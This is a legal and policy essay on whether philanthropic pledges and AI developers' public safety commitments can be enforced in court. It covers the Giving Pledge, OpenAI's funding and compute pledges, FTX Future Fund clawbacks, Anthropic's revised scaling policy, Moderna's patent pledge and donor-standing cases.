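The Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive think tank, reviewed the Giving Pledge in July 2025, when 256 individuals, couples and families had signed it. Among the original 57 signers, the institute found one living couple, John and Laura Arnold, who had given away half of their wealth (Fortune, 2026). Of 22 American signers who had died, eight (36%) had met that target, either in their lifetimes or through their estates. One of the eight, Chuck Feeney, had given away his entire $8 billion fortune.

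The figure for signers who have died is the fairer test. Living signers haven't broken their promise, since they can still keep it in their wills, and many have gained wealth faster than they have given it away. The researchers divided each dead signer's total giving by that giving plus their final wealth, so growth in the fortune lowered the result. That seems right for a promise to give a fraction. But 22 people is a small group, and we can learn little from it about founders in their thirties and forties.

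The institute may also have used a generous definition of giving. Almost 80% of the original signers' gifts went to their own foundations, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Is the Giving Pledge Living Up to Its Potential?* (2025). Chuck Collins, who co-wrote the institute's report, still does not want the pledge shut down. Signers who move money to a foundation at least give up the right to spend it on themselves, but most signers have not done this with half of their wealth.

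### OpenAI's $1 billion and its foundation's $25 billion

When OpenAI announced its founding as a nonprofit in December 2015, it said that Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Peter Thiel, Amazon Web Services and several other funders had committed $1 billion, of which it expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" in the next few years. OpenAI said in 2024 that the nonprofit had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Together, these donations came to roughly 13% of the $1 billion.

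OpenAI would have struggled to collect the rest of the $1 billion. The announcement gave no figure for any one donor, and it was the charity's description of the pledges rather than a promise by the donors. A private email, which OpenAI later published, was better evidence. In November 2015, Musk urged Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, to announce $1 billion and added, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide." A court could have calculated what Musk owed by subtracting the other donors' contributions from $1 billion. OpenAI could also have argued that it hired researchers in reliance on his promise, but it would have had to explain why it needed a billion dollars that it did not plan to spend soon. OpenAI does not appear to have sued any of its funders for the balance, and a claim now would probably be too late.

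OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, announced a $25 billion commitment when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The money is for health and curing diseases, and for "AI resilience", meaning technical ways to protect society from the risks of AI. The foundation named no recipients, set no deadline, and did not say how much would go to each field. Legally, this is closer to a charity's spending plan than to a pledge, so no AI safety group could sue for a share of it.

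What the foundation has paid so far is small next to the commitment, though it is growing quickly.

- In 2025 it awarded about $41 million to more than 200 organizations.
- In October 2026 it announced $50 million for 163 nonprofits working on community services, the arts and local journalism, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026).
- In the eight months to early December 2026 it approved $1 billion in grant commitments and paid out several hundred million dollars, as the Chinese technology news site IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reported.

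The $1 billion is 4% of the $25 billion and a different sort of obligation. Once the foundation signs an agreement with a particular grantee, that grantee can sue the foundation for a specific amount.

On paper, the foundation can afford the full $25 billion. A New York Times report, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), put its holdings at $167 billion at the end of 2025, but nearly all of that was OpenAI shares and rights to shares. It started 2025 with about $14 million on hand. To pay the full amount, it would have to sell a large block of shares, borrow against them, or give shares away.

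Tax law does not set a timetable either. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year, but the OpenAI Foundation is not a private foundation. A 5% rule applied to $167 billion would require about $8 billion a year and use up the whole commitment in about three years. The foundation's directors are currently best placed to insist on faster spending. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), written by critics, reports that all but two of the eleven also sit on the company's board. They may therefore be reluctant to see the foundation sell the company's shares.

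### Giving the money away first

A donor who wants to be held to a pledge can hand over the property now and decide later which causes will get it, without needing a court to enforce the pledge.

The quickest way to hold a funder to a pledge is a donor-advised fund. The donor gives cash or shares to a sponsoring charity, which keeps an account in the donor's name. The gift is complete and the charity owns the money, so the donor can take a tax deduction straight away but can only recommend grants. This mattered to Emily and Malcolm Fairbairn, two California investors who gave Fidelity Charitable about $100 million in shares in 2017. They sued because it sold the shares quickly, which they said lowered the price, and in 2021 a federal judge ruled for Fidelity.

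A private foundation gives donors more control because they can run its board, but they cannot take the money back. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, whose organization Coefficient Giving funds AI safety along with global health and other causes, have done something similar with their shares in Anthropic. According to Pollard, their spokesperson said they moved the stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. They have not named the nonprofit, so outsiders cannot check the terms. Even so, their position is quite different from that of Anthropic's founders, who could still keep everything.

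These transfers bind the donor to charity in general, not to AI safety. A founder could put $10 billion into a donor-advised fund for AI safety research, then recommend that all of it go to opera houses. The sponsor has no annual payout requirement for the account, so the money might also sit there for decades, which is a serious gap if the risks come soon.

A signed grant agreement deals with both problems. The grantee promises to do certain work and report on it, and the funder promises to pay on certain dates. Each promise is consideration for the other, so a court doesn't have to strain to find a bargain, as Cardozo did. Much depends on the terms, though, because funders write these agreements and may reserve the right to stop paying for any reason, in which case they have promised very little.

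Even under a firm grant agreement, like an English deed, the donor still holds any money not yet paid, so the charity is protected only while the donor can pay.

### The FTX Future Fund

AI safety groups learned in November 2022 that pledges can go unpaid when a funder runs out of money. The FTX Future Fund had started that February with money from Sam Bankman-Fried and colleagues at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It made grants to reduce long-term risks to humanity, including risks from AI, and by September it had committed about $160 million. On November 10, as FTX was collapsing, the fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honor many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

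Some grantees had hired people or left jobs because they expected money that never came. Under the tests in the charity cases, many of them had strong claims, because the funder had promised a fixed sum to a named recipient in writing and they had relied on the promise. But the funder had no money to pay them. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, invited affected grantees to apply for replacement funding, which was probably worth more to most of them than a lawsuit.

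A binding pledge doesn't help a charity much when the funder goes bankrupt. Suppose the funder owes its customers $90 million, has promised a charity $10 million and has $20 million left. If the pledge is binding, the charity is an ordinary unsecured creditor and shares the $20 million with the customers in proportion to what each is owed, so it gets $2 million. It may get less, because secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy are paid first. The customers can also argue that the pledge should not count, because the funder made it while insolvent and got nothing in return. The Kentucky court raised a similar objection in 1943.

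Groups that had already received their money could also lose it. Federal bankruptcy law lets the people running a bankrupt company's estate recover payments from the previous two years if the company was insolvent and did not get reasonably equivalent value in return, even if the recipient did nothing wrong. State laws often let them look back about four years. A recipient who gave value in good faith has a defense, but a charity that spent its grant on research has usually given the funder nothing that creditors can use. Pledges are hard to enforce because the donor gets nothing back, and completed gifts are easier to undo for the same reason. In 1998 Congress protected many ordinary donations, generally up to 15% of the donor's yearly income, but only if the donor was an individual who did not intend to defraud creditors.

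In December 2022 FTX's new managers asked recipients of FTX money to return it voluntarily and reserved the right to sue. They warned that giving an equal amount to another charity would not protect a recipient from a claim. Effective Ventures, two linked charities in Britain and the United States that housed several effective altruism projects, later agreed to pay back about $26.8 million, everything they had received from FTX in 2022. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, decided to return a $1.25 million grant because it thought the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors. In 2023 FTX's lawyers sought information about $6.5 million that the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, had received in 2022.

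A charity can reduce the danger by asking for money early, since the two-year period starts when the money is paid. It can also ask a funder to put the whole grant into a separate charity or trust at the start. FTX was unusual because its founder was a fraudster, but honest funders can go broke too. Much of the money now promised to AI safety depends on the share prices of a few AI companies, which could fall together.

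### Should these pledges bind?

One reason to enforce charitable pledges is that recipients need to plan, and this need is especially strong for AI safety groups. A research group that wants to hire a scientist away from an AI company has to offer a job that will still exist in three years. The field has also depended heavily on a few large funders, so one funder's change of mind can do a lot of damage. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the charity Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder, but a group can follow that advice only if it has other funders to turn to.

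A binding pledge gives any charity the freedom to displease its donor. This freedom matters more when the donors' wealth comes from AI companies, because a safety group that hopes for a founder's money may hesitate to criticize the founder's company. Donors also get public credit when they pledge, and it seems fair that they should give something up in return.

Donors have reasons to resist binding pledges. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on November 19 and closed at $87.64 two trading days later. A founder who pledged a fixed dollar sum at the opening price would have needed 27% more shares to cover it at that close. Pledging a percentage avoids this problem. Donors may also not yet know which groups are good, and Drennan's worry about donors having to keep paying a charity that has gone wrong applies here too.

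Tax rules also discourage binding pledges. A donor gets no deduction for a pledge until they pay it. If a donor is personally bound by a pledge and has their private foundation pay it, the tax authorities treat the payment as self-dealing, because the foundation has paid the donor's own debt. Wealthy donors who give through foundations therefore have a good reason to call their pledges nonbinding, even if they intend to pay.

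Most of these objections apply to promising money to a particular group. They are much weaker against giving shares to a foundation or donor-advised fund and choosing the groups later. The Anthropic founders cannot freely do that yet, since restrictions on selling or transferring their shares may last up to a year after the November offering, but they could set a date for it now. They also wouldn't have to give up their say in the company. Sataua reports that a founder can give away 98% of their shares and still help decide how to cast the founders' 50.1% of the shareholder vote.

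## Could a public safety commitment bind a developer because others relied on it?

Most safety commitments are promises about conduct, and the companies that made them got nothing in exchange, which usually rules out a contract. Someone who wants a court to enforce such a commitment has to turn to promissory estoppel, the rule that a promise can be binding because somebody relied on it.

Section 90(2) lets a charity collect a pledge without proving reliance, but it covers only promises to give money or property to a charity. A developer's promise to the public to test its models falls outside it, because the developer isn't giving property to anyone and the public is not a charity. A few AI promises could qualify. If a developer pledged a million dollars' worth of computing time to a nonprofit that tests AI models, an Iowa court might well treat that as a charitable subscription. It could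 hardly do the same for OpenAI's 2023 pledge of computing power, which was for the company's own researchers.

Advocates could ask a court to extend the rule to safety commitments by analogy. The drafters also waived proof of reliance for marriage settlements, in which someone promises property to a couple about to marry, so they evidently thought some promises outside charity deserved the same treatment. People may rely on safety commitments in ways that are just as hard to prove. But few states have adopted the rule even for charitable gifts, and a court that won't presume a hospital relied on a pledge is unlikely to presume the whole public relied on a safety commitment.

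The claimant must therefore meet the ordinary test by showing that the developer made a reasonably definite promise, that it should have expected people like the claimant to act on it, and that the claimant reasonably did so. The judge must also find that only enforcing the promise would avoid injustice. California, where several leading developers have their headquarters, requires a clear and unambiguous promise and some loss from relying on it. Delaware courts also require clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases.

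### Promises to keep a factory open

Workers and towns have tried this argument against companies that closed factories after talking publicly about keeping them open. In the late 1970s, U.S. Steel's managers in Youngstown, Ohio, campaigned to make two old mills profitable and implied to workers that the mills would stay open if the campaign succeeded. In November 1979 the company announced that it would close both mills, which employed about 3,500 people, and several union locals sued.

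The workers lost in *Local 1330 v. U.S. Steel* (1980). The federal appeals court accepted that they had responded wholeheartedly to the campaign. But the trial judge had found no definite promise to keep the mills open, and had noted that the statements came from local employees and public relations staff, not the company's officers. He had also found that the mills never became profitable, and the appeals court relied mainly on this finding. The workers measured profit by subtracting only the direct costs of running the mills from their revenue, while the company also subtracted a share of its fixed costs. The court accepted the company's method.

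Ypsilanti Township, in Michigan, could prove its reliance more easily because it had given up tax revenue. It granted General Motors tax breaks in 1984 and 1988 for the Willow Run car plant. The plant's manager told a 1988 hearing that the latest project, given favorable market demand, would let the plant "maintain continuous employment for our employees". GM later decided to move the work to Texas. In February 1993 a trial judge ordered it to keep making the cars at Willow Run, reasoning that GM had lulled the community into giving up millions of dollars needed for schools and other services.

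A Michigan appeals court reversed that order in *Ypsilanti v. General Motors* (1993). Companies that want tax breaks nearly always talk about jobs, so the judges treated the manager's statement as "puffery" and thought the township could not reasonably rely on it.

Courts can enforce a promise about conduct because someone relied on it, so these claims failed for other reasons. In 1982 Dan Cohen, who worked on a Minnesota election campaign, gave reporters damaging documents about a rival candidate after they promised not to name him. Their editors published his name anyway, and he lost his job. In 1992 the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld his $200,000 award under promissory estoppel. The reporters had made a clear promise to one man, who acted on it that day and suffered an obvious loss.

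Developers' commitments fall somewhere between the reporters' promise and the plant manager's remark. They are usually written, officers approve them, and many use the word "will". Some parts are very definite. Anthropic originally promised to test its models at least every three months, and Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in the policy's online history that it once finished a round of tests three days late. A judge could easily find that it had broken that promise, although it is hard to imagine who lost anything by it. Other parts are more like U.S. Steel's talk of profit. A promise to keep risk at "acceptable levels" depends on the developer's own measurement, by a method it can choose.

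### Who could claim to have relied

Section 90(1) protects both the person to whom a company made a promise and a third person whose reliance the company should have expected. In principle, then, a company could be liable to a reader of its website, but only if the reader did something because of the promise.

Governments seem the most natural claimants, because they often accept voluntary commitments while they decide whether to regulate. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, describes this as a normal stage in making rules, citing airline trade associations, which set safety standards that federal regulators later built on. But a government would have to show that it would have legislated if the companies had promised nothing. That would be hard, because legislatures have many members, who vote for many reasons. When California's governor vetoed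 SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of the largest AI models, his main stated objection was that it singled out models by size and cost, not that companies had already made voluntary commitments.

Governments have also used the companies' frameworks as a model for laws, not only as a substitute for them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, names California, New York and the European Union as examples. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk management was still voluntary but that a few jurisdictions were starting to require some of it. A government that regrets trusting a company can still pass a law, so it is difficult to argue that only a court can prevent injustice.

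Employees have a better case. A researcher may turn down other offers, or leave a university, because a company has promised to take safety seriously, and companies advertise their commitments partly to attract such people. California courts have protected workers who gave up a job because of a promise. In *Toscano v. Greene Music* (2004), a man quit his job at one piano dealer to take an offer from another, which then fell through. The court held that he could recover the wages he would have earned if he had stayed. An AI researcher would have trouble proving a loss, because the company did hire them and probably paid more than their last employer.

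In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the California Supreme Court ruled by four votes to three that an employer may end a policy of indefinite length after a reasonable time, if it gives reasonable notice and does not take away benefits that workers have already earned. Pacific Bell had told its managers in 1986 that it would find them other positions if their jobs disappeared, and that it would keep this policy unless a change materially affected its business plan. It dropped the policy in 1992 without claiming that such a change had happened. The dissenters thought the company should have had to meet its own condition. The case is probably the closest California precedent for a dispute over a revised safety framework, and it favors the developer.

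Customers mostly have written contracts, which often state that they contain the whole agreement. A business that chose a model because of the developer's safety framework could usually stop paying for it, so its loss would be small. The commitment could matter more if the model injures someone. Wildeford points out that courts judge carelessness partly by what similar companies do, so a widely adopted safety commitment could help show what reasonable care requires, even if nobody could enforce the commitment itself.

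Negligence law can also impose a duty on someone who leads others to rely on a safeguard. In *Indian Towing v. United States* (1955), a tug ran aground after the light in a Coast Guard lighthouse failed. The Supreme Court said the Coast Guard did not have to run a lighthouse there, but once it had led sailors to rely on the light, it had to take care to keep it working or warn them that it had failed. A developer that announced a safeguard and then switched it off without warning might face a similar claim. But these claims generally require physical harm, so they cannot make a company keep a promise before anything goes wrong.

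Rival developers may have acted on each other's promises. According to Anthropic's announcement of its revised policy (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of Anthropic's own in 2023. If a rival had held back a profitable model because Anthropic had promised to do the same, it would have suffered a measurable loss. I am not aware of any company that claims to have done this, and companies have protected themselves in case their rivals do not hold back. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, lets it relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A company that has prepared for its rivals to break their promises will find it difficult to argue in court that it relied on them.

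Donors have most obviously given something up, because they gave money. But a donor to an AI charity who can show that the gift came with conditions does not need to argue that a public statement led them to give.

All these claimants would have to show that it was reasonable to rely on a promise that its maker called voluntary. This test is partly circular, as it is for charities, because reliance is more reasonable if courts enforce such promises. But a judge in the first such case would see that AI companies often change their promises in public, which would make reliance harder to justify. Google, for example, said in 2018 that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance, and removed that commitment in 2025.

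### OpenAI's 20% of its computing power

OpenAI made its pledge in July 2023, when it announced Superalignment, a new team to work on controlling AI smarter than people. It said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over the next four years. Less than a year later, it disbanded the team. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never provided the 20% and repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power.

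This is among the most definite promises an AI developer has made, with a percentage, a base and a period. Outsiders could not have checked whether OpenAI was keeping it, because the company did not publish how much computing power it had secured, but a court could order it to hand over its records. Because the wording is in the present tense, OpenAI might argue that it was only describing a plan. I think this argument is weak, since the company publicized the figure to show how serious it was.

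OpenAI would have better arguments about whether it broke the promise. The four years do not end until July 2027, and the announcement had no schedule, so the company could have provided all the computing power in the last year. Claimants would answer that disbanding the team showed that OpenAI would not keep the promise. OpenAI could reply that it had pledged the computing power to the problem and not only to the team, since it said in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute. Altman took roughly this line in August 2024, after several senators had asked about the pledge, writing that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety work "across the entire company". That may be more computing power than OpenAI originally pledged, because its total had grown, but the commitment is also much easier to meet, since a company can describe a lot of ordinary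 product work as safety.

The claimants would then need to prove reliance. The obvious candidates are the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, but neither joined OpenAI because of the pledge, which came in July 2023. Sutskever was a co-founder, and Leike arrived in 2021. Leike wrote when he resigned that he had joined because he thought OpenAI "would be the best place in the world to do this research", as Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* reported. His decision to stay after the pledge might count as reliance if he could show that he would otherwise have left, since reliance includes holding back from acting.

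A researcher who joined the team later in 2023 would be in a stronger position, because OpenAI used the same announcement to recruit. Suppose she gave up a university post paying $150,000 a year for a job at OpenAI paying $400,000, and left when the team closed. She relied on the promise, and OpenAI should have expected her to. But if she stayed for ten months, she earned about $208,000 more than she would have at the university. She could argue that she lost an academic career she cannot easily resume, and *Toscano* gives her some support. Even so, a court would probably compensate her for that career rather than order OpenAI to devote computing power to the research. Members of the public had the most at stake in the research, but hardly any of them did anything differently because of the pledge.

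If OpenAI never meant to provide the computing power, she could also sue for fraud. She would have to prove what its leaders intended in July 2023. Later refusals do not prove that, because a company that meant its promise would also be likely to refuse if it later wanted the chips for something else.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, set out what the company would do as its models became more dangerous. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as saying that the policy's system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind. Later versions made the promise explicit. The last to do so was Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which the company replaced in February 2026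 with its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| | May 2025 version | February 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | Anthropic will delay only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead |
| Safeguards for more dangerous models | Requirements for Anthropic, many of them not yet written | Recommendations for the industry, which "we cannot commit to following" unilaterally |
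| If a rival goes ahead without safeguards | "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" | The main reason for the new approach |
| Changes to the policy | The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body | The same |

The ASL-3 standard is a set of protections against, among other things, criminals stealing model weights. Anthropic put these protections in place in May 2025, so by February 2026 the sentence about pausing in the first row had little remaining effect. The broader promise still mattered, because Anthropic had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But it had never defined the safeguards for the next level, ASL-4, so a court asked to enforce the pause would have had to decide which safeguards Anthropic needed before it could continue.

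The company gave several reasons for the change. It had found that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and governments had been slow to act. It said some of the protections it expected to need might be impossible for a single company, citing a RAND report's finding that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". It also argued that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

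Many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some now regard AI companies' safety commitments as worthless, and asks, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" The critics have a good point. Everyone knew in 2023 that a promise to pause would have to withstand competition, and such a promise is worth little if it lapses when pausing becomes expensive.

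Legally, though, Anthropic's position is strong. It had reserved the right to revise the policy, and it followed its own procedure. A judge might call the whole policy illusory, the contract law term for a promise that the person making it can drop at will. Anyone who read the policy could see that it might change, and Anthropic published eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026.

The 2025 text does give a claimant one argument. In a footnote, Anthropic said competition might lead it to lower its safeguards, but only if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. In that case, Anthropic also promised to acknowledge the overall risk and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate. When it changed the policy in February 2026, it wrote that the situation in which others raced ahead while one developer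 paused had "not yet arisen". It therefore used its general power to revise the policy instead of the narrow exception, which had conditions attached. A claimant could argue that a company shouldn't be able to escape a specific condition in this way. Pacific Bell's managers made much the same argument and lost by one vote.

A claim would be much stronger if a developer broke its framework before changing it. Anthropic had made a definite, easily kept promise to update the public version before any change took effect. If it had secretly trained a model in breach of the old policy and then rewritten the policy, its right to revise would have been little defense. A framework therefore has some force even though the company can change it, because people know which rules apply until it announces new ones. The company can still announce new rules as soon as the old ones become burdensome.

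The claimant would still need to have relied on the promise and lost something. An employee who joined Anthropic because of the pause commitment probably owns shares that have made them rich, so a loss would be hard to show. Members of the public may be in more danger, but it is hard to identify anything they did because of the policy. A judge would also be reluctant to tell an AI company when to stop training based on a document the company called voluntary. Advocates would answer that justice requires enforcement here because nobody can compensate the public after a catastrophe. I find this persuasive as an argument for a statute, but section 90 is about enforcing promises, and the argument would be just as good if nobody had promised anything.

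### Moderna's patent pledge

Patent holders have made promises to the whole world for years, and an English judge has ruled on one of them. In October 2020 the vaccine maker Moderna announced that "while the pandemic continues" it would not enforce its COVID-19 patents against others making COVID-19 vaccines. In March 2022 it limited that promise to vaccines for 92 poorer countries. It then sued Pfizer and BioNTech over their vaccine. They argued that the 2020 pledge protected them until May 2023, when the World Health Organization declared the emergency over.

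In the High Court's *Pfizer Inc & Anor v Modernatx Inc* (2024), Mr Justice Richards held that Moderna's pledge did have a legal effect. A patent is a right to stop other people from using an invention, so a patent holder that publicly says it will not enforce the patent has consented to that use. It didn't matter that Moderna had not named Pfizer, or that Pfizer was already developing its vaccine. Pfizer and BioNTech therefore had permission for the 17 months from October 2020 to March 2022, even though they had neither paid for it nor relied on it. The permission had value because the English courts held one of Moderna's patents valid and infringed, and the Court of Appeal upheld that finding in *ModernaTX -v- Pfizer and others* (2025).

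But Moderna could withdraw its consent at any time without notice. To prevent that, Pfizer and BioNTech needed a contract, so they argued that Moderna had made an offer, which they had accepted by making vaccines. The judge applied the law of Massachusetts, where Moderna is based, and rejected this argument for two main reasons.

The pledge ended with a long paragraph of the kind American companies add to protect themselves against shareholder lawsuits. It identified Moderna's position on its patents as a forward-looking statement and said such statements were "neither promises nor guarantees". Pfizer and BioNTech argued that this was standard wording meant for investors. Richards agreed that it was largely boilerplate, but thought a reasonable vaccine maker would read it too and conclude that Moderna was not making an offer. It also mattered that the pledge did not make clear when the pandemic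 would count as over.

Even if the pledge had been an offer, Pfizer and BioNTech had not accepted it. They had begun developing their vaccine and signed supply contracts before the pledge, and they admitted that they had not relied on it. The judge, Richards, compared their work to returning a lost watch, which someone might do for the reward or out of honesty. Since they would have made the vaccine anyway, their work did not show acceptance. Judge Lehman had made a similar objection in *Gainsburg*, the New York hospital case. The majority there was willing to overlook it for a charity, but Richards had no reason to do so for Pfizer.

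Jorge Contreras, a law professor who studies patent pledges, argues in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Moderna's U.K. Vaccine Patent Pledge Cut Short by Boilerplate* (2024) that the judge gave the standard wording too much weight and let Moderna out of its promise 14 months early. He worries about the effect on industries such as telecommunications and computing, where companies build products relying on each other's pledges. The judge said that a manufacturer who needed certainty could have asked Moderna for a proper license, and would probably have got one. This is reasonable for a drug company with lawyers, but a member of the public cannot ask an AI developer for a contract to test its models. Any developer that sells shares to the public also has the same reason as Moderna to add this wording to whatever it publishes.

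In 2024, OpenAI pledged to use its patents only defensively, as long as the other party does not bring or threaten claims against OpenAI or its users, help others to do so, or otherwise harm them. Unlike Moderna, OpenAI did not tie its pledge to an event such as the end of a pandemic, and its statement contains no denial that it is a promise. That makes it look more like an offer. But it is hard to know what counts as harming OpenAI or its users, so a competitor that takes OpenAI's customers might not know whether the pledge covers it. Under the reasoning in the Moderna case, a company using one of OpenAI's patented methods in Britain would have consent until OpenAI withdrew it. In the United States, a start-up that built its product because of the pledge could also defend itself by showing that it had relied on the pledge.

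OpenAI's safety commitments are harder to enforce than its patent pledge. A company breaks a patent pledge by suing somebody, who can then use the pledge as a defense. When a developer breaks a safety commitment by training or releasing a model, someone else has to sue, and needs a legal claim of their own. American courts allow promissory estoppel as the basis for a claim, but English courts generally allow it only as a defense. The English rule goes back to *Combe v Combe* (1951), in which a woman could not sue on her former husband's promise to pay her £100 a year. An English claimant who could prove they had relied on a developer's safety commitment would normally still need a contract.

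## When can a donor hold a charity to the purpose of a gift?

The pledge cases concern donors who have not paid. Once a donor has paid, the donor bears the risk that the charity will spend the money on something else. The donor does not have to show consideration or reliance. A charity that accepts money for a stated purpose has to use it for that purpose, and most of the litigation is about what the purpose was and who can sue to enforce it.

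### How wording decides the kind of gift

Suppose a donor who cares about malaria gives a university $1 million. The university's duties depend on what the donor writes in the letter.

| The donor writes | Kind of gift | What the university has to do |
|---|---|---|
| "I give $1 million to the university." | Gift for general purposes | Spend it on anything within its charter |
| "I give $1 million to the university for research on malaria." | Restricted gift, which many courts treat as a charitable trust | Spend it only on malaria research |
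| "I give $1 million to the university for its malaria laboratory. If the laboratory closes, the money goes to the city hospital." | Conditional gift | Give up the money if the laboratory closes |
| "I give $1 million to the university as trustee, to invest and to spend the income on malaria research." | Express charitable trust | Keep the fund separate and spend the income only on malaria research |

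If a donor writes only "I hope the university will spend this on malaria", most courts would treat the words as a wish that the university may ignore.

The distinction between the first two rows comes from section 28 of the Restatement (Third) of Trusts, the American Law Institute's summary of trust law. Under the drafters' comments, an outright gift to a charitable institution, or one for its general purposes, creates no trust. A gift for a specific purpose does create one, with the institution as trustee, even if nobody used the word "trust". Weisbord and de Borja (2025), in *Restricted Charitable Gifts to the Government*, quote the drafters' examples, which include medical research, "perhaps on a particular disease", and a scholarship fund in a certain field. Some courts instead call a gift for a specific purpose an outright gift with a restriction. The label rarely changes the charity's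 duty, and New York's highest court held in 1939 that a charity must follow a donor's clear direction either way. But the label can affect who may sue, because some rules that help donors apply only to trusts.

With a conditional gift, the university owns the money outright until the condition fails. No court will order it to keep the laboratory open, but it loses the money if the laboratory closes. Judges regard that loss as harsh, so they tend to read unclear wording as a trust, and even the phrase "on condition that" may not be enough to create a conditional gift. A donor who wants one should therefore spell out who gets the money if the condition fails. It is usually safer to name another charity, because donors who name themselves may lose their tax deduction unless the chance of getting the money back is negligible.

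Even a gift for general purposes has limits, because a charity can spend money only on the purposes in its charter. A malaria charity, for example, can't spend an unrestricted gift on an opera house. A charter whose purpose is to benefit humanity gives a donor much less protection, because it allows many more uses of the money.

### Who can go to court

For a long time, a donor who found that a charity had ignored a restriction could do little except complain to the state attorney general. The Restatement (Second) of Trusts (1959) listed who could sue to enforce a charitable trust: the attorney general or another public officer, a fellow trustee, and anyone with a special interest in the trust. It expressly excluded the person who created the trust and that person's heirs. The theory was that the donor had given up the property. The rule also spared charities from lawsuits by everybody with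 a grievance.

The Supreme Court of California said in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* (1964) that a charity has to use its money for the purpose for which it received it, and that spending it on something else that benefits the public is not enough. The college had trained osteopaths since 1914 and had raised money to do so. In 1961 most of its trustees voted for changes that would turn it into an ordinary medical school, and three of the 26 trustees sued. The attorney general declined to act because he thought the changes "would not be detrimental to the public interest", which Justice Traynor, writing for the court, called the wrong test. Any AI charity whose leaders decide that a different use of its money would do humanity more good would face the same objection.

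The court let the three trustees sue because an attorney general may never hear of misconduct and has many other duties. Traynor also observed that donors who direct how a charity uses their gifts have an interest of their own, although no donor was suing. Despite the trustees' victory, the college became an ordinary medical school and is now part of the University of California, Irvine.

Connecticut's highest court kept the older rule in *Carl J. Herzog Foundation, Inc. v. University of Bridgeport* (1997). The foundation had given the university $250,000 in 1987 and 1988 for scholarships for disadvantaged students in medical fields, and the university used the money for nursing students. The university closed its nursing school in June 1991. The foundation learned of this five months later and came to believe that its money had gone into the university's general funds. It asked for a court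 order making the university put the $250,000 back in a separate fund or give it to a local foundation that would honor the terms.

The judges held that the foundation could not sue, even if its allegations were true, because it had not reserved any right over the gift, such as a right to take it back or redirect it. The foundation relied on a state statute that let a charity drop a restriction with the donor's written consent. An intermediate court had found it odd for a legislature to require the donor's consent and then deny the donor a hearing when the charity never asked for it. The highest court replied that the drafters of the uniform act behind the statute had written that the donor "has no right to enforce the restriction". They had wanted to protect donors' tax deductions, which are at risk when donors keep control of their gifts. A Connecticut charity could therefore drop a restriction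 without asking for consent, and a donor who had reserved no right over the gift could not sue, though the attorney general might still act.

New York took the opposite view in a case with worse facts. In 1971 R. Brinkley Smithers promised $10 million to St. Luke's-Roosevelt Hospital for an alcoholism treatment center, and the hospital bought a building for it. By 1978 Smithers thought the hospital was not keeping its side of the arrangement, and he stopped paying after giving slightly more than half of the money. The hospital's president later persuaded him to finish the gift, and in October 1983 Smithers sent a final contribution with a letter restricting it to the center. The president signed the letter, accepting the gift "subject to the restrictions set forth in this letter".

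Smithers died in January 1994. Fourteen months later, the hospital announced that it would sell the building and move the center into a hospital ward. His widow, Adele Smithers, demanded the accounts. In May 1995 the hospital admitted that it had been moving money from the center's endowment into its general fund since before Smithers died. The attorney general got the hospital to return nearly $5 million, but not the income the endowment had lost. In 1998 he agreed that the hospital could sell the building and put only $1 million of the proceeds into the endowment, and Mrs. Smithers sued on behalf of her husband's estate.

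In *Smithers v. St. Luke's-Roosevelt Hospital Center*, Justice Ellerin (2001) held for the majority of an appeals court that the estate could sue alongside the attorney general. She reasoned that a donor is better placed than the attorney general to watch how a gift is used, and that the 1998 deal would have stood if Mrs. Smithers had not gone to court. While the appeal was pending, a newly elected attorney general negotiated a better deal, in which all the net proceeds would go to the purposes of the gift. His office changed its position twice during the case. A dissenting judge argued, as the Connecticut court had held, that a donor who keeps no right to take a gift back has no interest left to protect. The majority's view has prevailed in New York, where a trial court treated it as settled in 2013.

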